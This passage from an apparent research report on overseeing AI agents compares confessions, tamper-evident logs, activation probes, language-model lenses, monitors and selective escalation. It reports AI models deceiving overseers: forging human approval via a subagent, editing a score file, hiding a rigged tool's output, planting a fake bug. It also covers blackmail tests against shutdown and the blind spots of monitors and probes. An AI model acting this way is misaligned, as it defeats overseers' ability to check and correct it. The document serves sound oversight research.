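The obvious objection is that a system may not detect an error, or may detect it and withhold it. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. A stronger incentive to be honest cannot make a model report an error it has not detected.

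Confusion may also affect several channels at once. Suppose a monitor catches 8 of the 10 harmful actions in a day and the agents admit to 5. If the agents' admissions are independent of what the monitor catches, they will on average include one of the two actions it missed, raising the total to 9. If the agents admit only to errors that are also plain from their reasoning, and the monitor reads that reasoning, the total may remain at 8. Developers who want to know what confessions add should therefore count the errors that confessions reveal and other checks miss.

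Deliberate concealment is a harder objection to answer. The argument that honesty is the easiest way to earn reward applies to a model that is trying to earn reward in training, but it gives less assurance about a model that would accept a lower score to protect some other goal. The best reply is to treat admissions and silence differently. An admission shows the overseer where to look and is usually easy to check, so it is useful even from a system that nobody fully trusts. Overseers should not scrutinize an action less just because the system reported no problem with it, though automation bias makes this difficult in practice.

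Randomly checking actions that the system did not report would counter this tendency and also show how much it leaves out. If the agents report 5 of the 10 harmful actions each day, the other 5 are among 995 unreported actions. A reviewer who reads 30 of these a day at random will find a harmful one about once a week. Over a few months, these checks would reveal a system that regularly fails to report its errors, but they would be far too slow to catch one that had just started to hide them.

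## The case for evidence the system does not write itself

An overseer needs something to compare an agent's report with to find out what it leaves out. Advocates of independent evidence want overseers to have it from the start, so that no important judgement rests on the system's own account. That account has large gaps. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) used a keyword search to check whether open models mentioned a misleading hint in 10,506 cases where they had followed it. In 55.4% of cases the model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning, and in 11.8% it didn't mention the hint at all.

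The alternatives are external records, which show what the system did and what changed as a result, and measurements taken inside the model.

### Action logs and outcome checks

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls an agent's work verifiable when evidence "outside the model's own narrative" can settle whether the agent succeeded, whether it followed policy and whether it caused important side effects. In the research it reviews, up to August 2026, the evidence that agents can act in more places is stronger than the evidence that anyone can verify what they do there.

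How much an overseer can verify depends heavily on the interface the agent acts through. A typed tool call names an operation and its arguments, such as "delete branch" and the name of the branch. The service that receives it can authenticate the caller, check the request, record it and return a structured result. An agent that clicks through a website leaves screenshots and mouse positions, from which somebody has to work out what it did. Zhu and Cai therefore suggest that a narrow coding agent with tests and a version-control diff (a line-by-line list of changes) may be easier to verify than a stronger model that works through a screen.

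For the agent that tried to delete shared branches, a useful log entry would contain:

- the agent's identity and the user on whose authority it acted
- the exact command and its arguments
- the permission that covered the command, and who granted it
- the server's response
- the state of the shared branches before and after
- the time and the entry's place in the sequence

It matters who gave the permission. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes an audit in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a subagent approve its action and then used the approval as if a person had given it. A log that recorded only "approved" would have supported the deception, but including the approver's account would have exposed it.

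The agent must also be unable to rewrite the log. Separate software should write the entries, using credentials the agent does not have, and should only add new entries, never change old ones. The software can make changes detectable by giving each entry a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone alters entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An intruder with full control could recompute all the hashes, so the operator regularly deposits the latest one with an outside party. The recomputed hashes would then not match the deposited one.

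This shows that nobody altered the entries after the software wrote them, but not that the log is complete. If an agent acts through a route the software doesn't record, the log stays intact but omits those actions. Third-party records can reveal the omission. For example, if a code-hosting company's records show 14 deletions and the agent's log shows 12, two deletions went through an unrecorded route.

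An outcome check compares the resulting state with what the user wanted, and Zhu and Cai stress that asking the same model whether it succeeded cannot replace this check. But the outcome alone can mislead. In another audit that Gurnee and colleagues describe, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file. The score looked better, and only a record of the changes would show that the system was unchanged. In a test, a rigged calculator returned 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the difference. A check of the answer would pass, but the tool's record shows that the answer did not come from the tool.

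Logs seldom show why a system acted, because the same command can result from a misunderstanding or from sabotage. A sequence of actions sometimes narrows the possibilities. For example, carelessness is a poor explanation when an agent reads the grading file, edits the score and then deletes its command history. A single deletion may remain ambiguous, and such cases are the main reason to examine the model's internals as well.

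### How a probe works

A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, before it produces words again. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that gives each of those numbers a weight and adds up the results. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks:

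1. Researchers collect texts and label each one as harmful or harmless.
2. They run the texts through the model and save the activations from one middle layer, with one list of numbers per token.
3. They find the weights that best separate the harmful texts from the harmless ones.
4. They choose a threshold using a separate set of texts.
5. In use, the probe scores the activations that the model produces anyway, and a score above the threshold triggers a response.

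For the simplest version, the score is

score = σ(average of *w* · *x* over all tokens + *b*)

where *x* is the activation at a token, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, with an average of (1.5, 0.5), weights of (2, −1) and a constant of −1.5. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 1, and σ(1) is 0.73.

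The score means a 73% chance of harm only if harmful texts are as common in use as they were in training. If half the training texts were harmful but only 1 in 100 real requests is, the same evidence implies a chance of about 2.7%. The score mainly measures how closely a text resembles the harmful examples, and it becomes useful to an overseer once somebody has measured the detection and false-alarm rates at a given threshold.

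### Accuracy and cost compared with text monitors

Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with Gemini models that read the same requests as text. The weighted error in this table counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | Selected probe | Simple linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
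| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks within very long inputs missed | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Weighted error | 2.0% | 2.6% | 6.2% |

The simple probe fails on long inputs because it averages over every token, so one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely changes the average. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Kramár and colleagues describe their probes as better than the language models in one part of the paper and comparable in another, and the results in the table support "comparable".

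The difference in computation is much clearer. A text monitor needs more than 10,000 times as much as a probe, because it runs a whole model over the text again, while a probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) gives approximate formulas for a text of *L* tokens: 2*PL* operations for a text monitor with *P* parameters, and *LH* + 2*H* for an averaging probe on activations of *H* numbers. With 1,000 tokens, 8 billion parameters and 5,000 numbers per activation, that is 16 trillion operations against 5 million. Text monitors need even more computation when they watch agents. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that if a monitor re-reads the whole history at every step, its computation grows with the square of the history's length. Over 100 messages of equal length, it reads the equivalent of 5,050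 messages.

The cheapest accurate arrangement uses both a probe and a language model. In Kramár and colleagues' version, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini Flash. This had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that combining the two consistently beat using probes alone.

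These probes screen user requests, but an overseer of agents needs to know what the agent is doing. *AgentDecept* (2026) comes closer to this by testing probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation on records of Gemini agents at work. Despite an AUROC of 0.979, the falsification probe caught only 56.8% of the runs with falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

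The false-alarm rate also understates how often harmless runs would be flagged, because it applies to each turn, while the detection rate applies to whole runs. If false alarms were independent, 45% of harmless 30-turn runs would contain at least one at the 2% threshold, and 26% at the 1% threshold. A reviewer who had to open every flagged run would soon be overwhelmed.

For these probes, the researchers replayed the records through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations rather than Gemini's. The result shows that a second model's activations on a transcript contain a useful signal. Replay is therefore a sophisticated way of reading the text. It also removes most of the computational advantage of probes, since the second model has to process the whole transcript. Replaying the 1,000-token text in the example through a 32-billion-parameter model would take 64 trillion operations,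 four times as many as the text monitor. *When Do Model Internals Help?* tested this kind of replay and found that text monitors were generally more accurate on complete responses.

### Translating activations into words

A probe tests for one property that somebody chose in advance, while a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, produces an open-ended description of an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the method. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into English. A second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the English alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

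Using a verbalizer differs from asking a model what it was thinking. The model's reply is new text, shaped by whatever its training rewarded in conversation. The verbalizer works from the activation at the moment in question and is trained to convey information about that activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI investigators with NLAs outperformed baselines at identifying what was wrong with an intentionally misaligned model.

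The descriptions can still contain inventions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that users judge an NLA mainly by its reconstruction score, although nothing in the training forces the text to be faithful. The score compares the similarity between the rebuilt and original activations with the similarity expected by chance:

adjusted score = (similarity − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

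With a similarity of 0.8 and a chance level of 0.2, the adjusted score for the whole description is 0.75. If the description makes four claims, the score doesn't show which of them the reconstructor relied on, and the verbalizer could have made up the one the overseer cares about.

### Gurnee and colleagues' lens

Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, developed a cheaper method called the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. It lists the words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to say, now or later, even if it never says them. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activation *h* would change the model's final layer at the same token and every later one. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*, and then

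word scores = softmax(*W* × norm(*Jh*))

where *W* is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final layer into word scores, "norm" rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into proportions. The averaging separates what the state generally disposes the model to say from what it happens to be about to say in one context.

Gurnee and colleagues' main finding is that a small part of the model's activity carries most of what it can report. They call the part that the lens captures the J-space, and it never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought of an item, such as a sport, and the researchers replaced part of its internal representation of that item with the corresponding part for another item. The new item appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space part, but in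 only 5% when they swapped everything else. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still judge the sentiment of a text or answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. The researchers compare this with *global workspace theory* in neuroscience, which holds that people are conscious of the small amount of information that the brain makes available to many of its processes at once.

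The lens would give an overseer a short list of unspoken words at each point in a transcript. In one audit, Opus 4.6 looked for a bug in an operating-system kernel, failed to find one, and decided to insert a fake one. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed plans and "fake" on the verb "add", before its text contained any hint of deception.

A second case shows why an overseer might want such evidence even when a model behaves well. Researchers placed Sonnet 4.5 in a test scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the J-space directions for words about tests and fiction, the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It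 still declined in most runs, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test, but an overseer who had seen only the first 180 runs would have been too confident in that behaviour.

The lens also detected hidden objectives that researchers had deliberately trained into models. One model secretly tried to cater to the known biases of the systems that scored it in training. The words "reward" and "bias" consistently appeared in the lens's readings of this model, even when it answered ordinary questions, and never appeared in readings of a model without the objective.

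Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens with NLAs by having an AI investigator assess 18 claims about six transcripts. The lens did about as well as NLAs in four of the six cases. It did much worse on a case of reward hacking, where it scored 4.5 out of 10 and NLAs scored 10.0, and on one where the model unexpectedly switched to Russian, where the scores were 6.0 and 9.9. The correct answers came from earlier NLA findings, so the test favoured NLAs.

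The lens can identify only concepts with single-token names, and its list of words doesn't show how the concepts relate. In an audit similar to the calculator test, it showed "hiding" before the tool had returned its wrong answer. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private, so an overseer who took the word as a confession would have been wrong. They also warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, and they do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be sufficient.

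### Correlates, new models and unexplained scores

A probe learns whatever feature separates its training examples, and that feature may only correlate with the behaviour that matters. A model playing a character with false beliefs says false things without deceiving the user who asked for the character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight published probes on such personas and reported failures on role-play. A probe that flags the character is responding to something other than lying, perhaps falsehood or fiction.

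Probes can also fail when the task changes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model says what the user wants to hear. One probe trained on an unusual type of lie had an AUROC of about 0.28 on other kinds of falsehood, meaning it ranked a true and a false statement in the wrong order about 72% of the time. Probes transferred better between sycophancy and other falsehoods in models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so a probe that works now may stop working after further training.

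How well a probe works also depends on the model. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested a probe that reads a model's activations after the model is asked whether it lied, and its balanced accuracy ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 across 12 models. A more serious concern, raised by *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), is that detectors on an earlier benchmark often failed to carry over between types of lie. This happened particularly when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie, which is when overseers most need internal evidence.

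Finally, a person who receives a score of 0.73 has no statement or reasoning step to check or dispute. Even specialists can misunderstand such a number. *Did you lie?* could reproduce an earlier probe's published performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy in its code. The earlier paper described a threshold that 1% of harmless samples would exceed, but the code set one that 1% of individual tokens would exceed.

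### Checking one kind of evidence against another

The best reply to the first objection is to intervene on the model's activations. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words about tests, the model's behaviour changed, which showed that those directions influenced it. Most probes have not passed a test like this. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) applies a more modest test to agents by giving a capable text monitor the same visible history and checking whether the activations improve its predictions. If they don't, the overseer gains only a monitor that needs less compute, which may still be worth having.

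External records can help developers check whether a probe still detects lies after the model or task changes. If a log records a failed test that the agent reported as passed, developers can label the report false without asking the model or interpreting its activations. A steady supply of such cases would let them recheck the probe after each training run. The cases would cover only falsehoods that leave a record, so a probe could pass this check and still miss lies about motives.

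A score that nobody can explain is acceptable if it is used only to choose what a reviewer examines. If a probe flags a run and the reviewer then compares the agent's report with the tool records, the reviewer bases the decision on the records. The same score would be a poor basis for blocking a user or withdrawing a model, because the person affected could not contest it.

Independent evidence also makes self-reports more useful. Suppose an overseer checks 200 of an agent's statements about its own actions against the logs and finds that 6 are false. With a 3% error rate, the overseer has reason to rely, within limits, on the agent's other routine statements about its actions. The error rate is much weaker evidence about the agent's explanations of its choices, which no log can confirm. If a reading of the model's internal state contradicts an explanation, that is a good reason to investigate.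 In Ferrara's experiment, for example, simple classifiers detected changes that the models themselves failed to report.

### What developers use

Google DeepMind says its research informed probes that now screen for cyberattack requests in public versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, reports that a linear probe used for a similar purpose performed almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 when both were set to refuse only 0.1% of ordinary chats.

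Anthropic uses activation-to-text methods mainly to audit models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on applying one such method, natural language autoencoders (NLAs), to Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In some cases the descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one. The paper also tests ways to reduce unsupported claims and cover long transcripts more efficiently, since both problems hinder wider use of NLAs.

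Everyday oversight of working agents uses more ordinary independent evidence: test results, version histories, and the commands that Anthropic's Claude Code monitor reads. In published uses, internal measurements help screen users' requests or help specialists audit a model. A programmer supervising an agent does not yet see readings of its activations alongside the diff.

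## The case for asking people less often

Full displays, chains of thought, confessions and logs all take time to read, and the people who favour them say little about how overseers will find that time. A fifth group treats human attention as the scarce resource in oversight, and argues that each needless request makes a person less likely to check the next one properly. This group would have software decide on most actions and ask a person only where human judgement is likely to change the outcome.

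### Spending a fixed number of reviews

*Selective escalation* means passing some actions to a person and deciding the rest automatically. If only a fixed number of reviews is possible, reviews are best used on the actions where they would prevent the most loss on average. The amount prevented depends on the chance that the action is harmful, the damage it would do and the chance that the reviewer would notice the problem.

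Suppose a team's agents propose 400 actions a day, and one reviewer can read 40 of them carefully enough to catch every problem:

| Action | Number per day | Chance of harm | Loss if harmful | Average loss per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete shared data | 10 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Install a new package | 30 | 1% | 300 | 3 |
| Edit a project file | 360 | 5% | 4 | 0.2 |

The reviewer should read all the deletions and installations, which account for 290 of the day's average loss of 362. Reading forty actions at random would cover 36 of that loss. Choosing actions only by their chance of harm is even worse, because the reviewer would spend the whole day on file edits and cover 8.

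The earlier rule for asking weighed the average loss from acting against a known burden of asking. Under a fixed budget, a request is worth making only if it is worth more than the review it displaces. Here, a new kind of request would have to prevent a loss of more than 3. If the team ran four times as many agents with the same reviewer, the 40 deletions would fill the day, and that threshold would rise to 20.

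### What a chain of delegated work can deliver

Reviews can improve work only so far. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, studies systems in which one model proposes something, another evaluates it and a final gate decides what to release. The paper's principle is to use the least oversight that still meets a quality target. By the *capacity* of a chain, Azevedo means the best quality it can deliver under any allocation of reviews. For a single stage,

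quality = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c* × *k*

where *s* is the share of outputs that are right without correction, *c* is the share of errors a reviewer catches and *k* is the share of outputs the reviewer reads. In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, the reviewer catches 65% of errors and the target is 80%. Reviews have to add 25 percentage points, and reading everything would add only 29, so the reviewer must read at least 85% of the outputs. A target of 85% quality is out of reach, and the only remedies are a better agent, a better reviewer or an easier task.

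These figures limit the case for asking less often. When an agent is right barely half the time, the reviewer can skip almost none of its outputs. If it were right 78% of the time, the reviewer could meet the same target by reading 14% of them.

In a longer chain, each stage inherits the errors of the one before. Take three stages that each get 80% of their work right when their input is good, with reviewers who catch 70% of errors. Azevedo's equations, without their allowance for outdated records, give these results:

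| Stages that people review | Quality of the final output |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| First only | 60% |
| Last only | 85% |
| All three | 92% |

One review at the end provides most of the benefit of three. However, this calculation assumes that errors are as easy to find at the end as when they first occur, and that nothing irreversible has happened in the meantime. If an agent deletes a shared branch in the first stage, the final review comes too late to prevent the damage. Azevedo recommends correcting early stages first, which makes the most sense when one early output feeds several later tasks.

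Azevedo also proves that a chain cannot carry more information than its weakest stage can, so reviewing the other stages does not raise that limit. The paper tests its equations mainly in simulations that make the same assumptions, including that a reviewer always catches the same fraction of errors, no matter how much they have already read.

### A reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption. The paper borrows the idea of a tiring reviewer from earlier research and applies it to coding agents. A monitor gives each proposed action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests, the capacity, and then gets worse:

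reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − capacity), with a minimum of 0.2

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests catches every dangerous action among the first 25, half of those around the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onward. A dangerous action can therefore get through because the monitor never escalated it or because a tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the escalation threshold reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second.

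Turan applied the model to 125 hand-labelled actions:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The earlier table of deletions and file edits helps explain why more requests can do harm. Asking about a file edit prevents an average loss of at most 0.2. Once the reviewer is past capacity, the same request also lowers the chance of catching a later problem by 2 percentage points. If one deletion is still to come, this adds 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 to the average loss, twice what the request could prevent.

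Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. Turan acknowledges that the paper's main result follows directly from that assumption, and proposes a study of real reviewers to replace it. The model also has no breaks, so a reviewer who tires never recovers.

The best share to escalate, 64%, would not carry over to ordinary use either. Turan's set contains 83 actions that count as dangerous, 52 of which only needed a person's approval. Where harmful actions are rare, the best share would probably be much lower. Even a perfect monitor that escalated exactly those 83 would let 37% of them through at a capacity of 25, because the reviewer would tire before the end. Two fresh reviewers who split the same requests would let through only 7%. In this model, adding a second reviewer would help far more than perfecting the monitor.

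Selective escalation also requires somebody to decide which requests are unnecessary. Turan had a language model stand in for human reviewers and label the 125 actions in three different roles. In the "pragmatic" role it called 87 of them safe, and in the "cautious" role it called 45 safe. The monitor's scores did not settle which requests were unnecessary, since it could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too.

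### Testing people and a monitor on the same commands

The experiment in which Anthropic planted a dangerous command among each tester's permission prompts, and also ran its monitor on the same commands, supplies some of the missing measurements. Besides the totals, Anthropic reports how often only the tester or only the monitor stopped the command, and subtraction gives the rest of this table:

| | Monitor blocked it | Monitor allowed it | Total |
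|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the monitor or the testers could stop a command, together they would stop 943, so adding the testers raises detection from 89.0% to just 89.6%. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the monitor missed if their refusals had been independent of its decisions. They caught 6, which suggests that those commands were harder for people to recognise too.

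A monitor that blocks the commands it flags keeps its 89% detection rate, but if a person can approve those commands, the share stopped could fall to 13%. That would happen if the person behaved like the testers, approving 800 of the 937 flagged commands and stopping only 137. The testers had no warning that the planted command was special, so people who see a rare, flagged request might do much better. Selective escalation relies on that improvement, which Anthropic did not measure.

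Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan assumed a similar decline, but from a far higher starting point. If detection fell steadily from 17% to 5% over the first 50 requests and then stayed there, escalating every action in Turan's set would catch about 7% of the dangerous ones, assuming they were evenly spread. A perfect monitor that escalated only the 83 dangerous actions would catch about 9%. Sending fewer requests would therefore achieve very little unless people also read them more carefully.

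Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Each tester encountered only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say that it assigned the timing at random, and people who reach 50 prompts may be those who click fastest.

Anthropic was testing its own product on people who had no project of their own to protect. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it planted. If it planted only a handful, the 116 misses might involve only one or two types of command. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the monitor blocked in these sessions.

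A second comparison, from real use, also favours the monitor. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the monitor. However, users chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may be doing different work. The figures also don't show the risk of an ordinary session in either mode, because they cover only flagged sessions.

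Many users had already stopped checking. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. For these users, the monitor adds a check where there was none, which is a stronger argument for it than the comparison with paid testers.

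### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code can also propose a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. One plan can cover dozens of commands, so it might be better to have people approve plans instead of single requests, but the rejection rates alone don't establish this.

The two rejection rates can't establish that, because nobody knows how many plans or commands users should have rejected. If 2% of commands are unwanted, users who reject 3% may be catching every one. If 60% of plans are flawed, users who reject 39% are accepting at least a third of the flawed ones. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different library.

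A plan may also leave out the detail that causes the harm. "Clean up old branches" would look fine in a plan, and the mistake would appear only in the delete command. Anthropic could test plans as it tested commands, by planting a dangerous step in some and counting how many people notice. Until someone runs that test, the case for plans is that they take up less of people's attention, and it remains unknown whether people oversee plans better than commands.

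### Evidence from outside Anthropic

No one appears to have independently replicated the experiment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, says that no earlier work had examined how developers decide on individual permission requests as they arise. Still, other researchers have found signs of the same problem.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. These were reports of problems, so they cannot show how often approval works. They do suggest that some requests fail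 because they leave out information the user needs, which sending fewer requests would not fix.

In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of developers who said they carefully review most or all generated code also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Most respondents were very concerned about leaked secrets and unsafe commands, but those who were more concerned did not report approving actions more carefully. For six of the seven types of action, developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other developers did. These are self-reports, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

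### From approving to interrupting

Approving fewer actions doesn't have to mean paying less attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its agents, found that newer users of Claude Code let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.)

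Anthropic interprets the increase in interruptions as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. That is plausible, but part of the increase may be interruptions replacing refusals, since a user who has switched off the prompts has to interrupt a command that a new user could refuse at the prompt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

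People interrupted agents only partly for oversight. The most common reason was to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic did not measure whether the interruptions prevented harm. Someone who notices an agent's mistake within a minute may still be too late to stop a delete command that takes a second.

The agent also stops by itself to ask questions. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This is some evidence that it asks more when it has more reason to be unsure, so it is more useful for the asking rule than a comparison with how often people interrupt the agent. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog summary, wrongly applies "more than twice as often" to that second comparison. The body of Anthropic's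 study says that the agent asks more often than people interrupt, but gives no ratio. Anthropic also points out that the agent may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action an AI takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit if regulators followed this advice. Its evidence supports the claim that experienced users prefer not to approve every action, but is much weaker on whether they catch as many problems when they work this way.

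### When code outgrows its reviewers

The clearest evidence that attention is limited comes from a software company that measured its code review for more than two years. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. By April 2026, developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and about 90% were labeled as AI-authored. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each had doubled.

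The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues count a human review as substantive if it includes a written comment, and that share fell from 39% to 21%. Scaled to 100 pull requests at the start, the figures work out as follows:

| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
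| Reviewed by a person, with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by a person, without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer did only about a tenth more substantive work. Most of the additional changes were approved without comment or received no human review. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the number of pull requests understates how much there was to read.

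There was more code than people could examine, but reviewers did not neglect AI-written code in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, and allowed for size, those labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging.

The company's records show no sudden drop in code quality. The share of reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have, or the human reviews may not have been catching much to begin with. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable to AI, with unlimited budgets for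 the tools and many new code bases, so its experience may not be typical.

Data from public projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others in AI research projects on GitHub, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the paper weighted its figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors may account for much of it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and another in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. People may be giving some AI-generated code extra attention while leaving much of the rest unreviewed.

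That would be sensible if somebody had chosen which changes to examine closely, as selective escalation requires, but an overloaded team may skip whatever arrives at a busy moment. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human approval, and keeping track of the code that people no longer review.

### Trust moves to the monitor

The main objection to asking people less often is that someone has to trust whatever decides when to ask. The monitor in Anthropic's experiment missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and if it replaces the person, those commands run. A monitor that misses one type of command also misses it in every session for every customer, whereas two tired reviewers may overlook different things.

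Outside testing can find some of these blind spots. The safety organisation Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, Apollo tested it again on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic commissioned the work, and the testers' attacks may differ from the mistakes agents make unprompted.

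A monitor can also make the agent look better than it is. Azevedo calls this *masking*. In one example, an agent is right 67% of the time, a corrector catches 70% of its errors, and the delivered work is right 90% of the time. Anyone who judges the agent by the delivered work will think it 35% more competent than it is, and may give it more freedom. Azevedo proposes recording results before and after correction.

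Even a count of blocked actions can mislead. Suppose agents propose 1,000 dangerous actions a month and the monitor blocks 890. If an update lowers the monitor's detection rate from 89% to 78%, it blocks 780, and 220 dangerous actions get through instead of 110. The overseer sees only a 12% fall in blocked actions, which looks as if the agents have improved.

Planting known dangerous commands would expose the problem. With 200 planted commands, a monitor that catches 89% should score within about 4 percentage points of that in 19 tests out of 20, so a fall to 78% would stand out. The commands would have to change regularly, because a fixed set would measure only failures somebody had already thought of. An organisation could test its reviewers the same way to find out whether people who see fewer requests read them more carefully.

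Some decisions will still reach a person, and these may be the hardest. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the monitor blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. By then the agent has repeatedly tried things that looked dangerous, and the user may have approved nothing by hand for weeks. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice applies here too, so a rare request needs to include what the agent was trying to do, what the monitor blocked and why. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

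## Does the written reasoning match what the model does?

When an agent hands a decision to a person, its written reasoning is often the quickest way to find out what it was trying to do. The person can rely on that reasoning only as far as it reflects what produced the action. Researchers have found several ways the two can differ, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported that written reasoning was a much poorer guide to behaviour in its newest model than in earlier ones.

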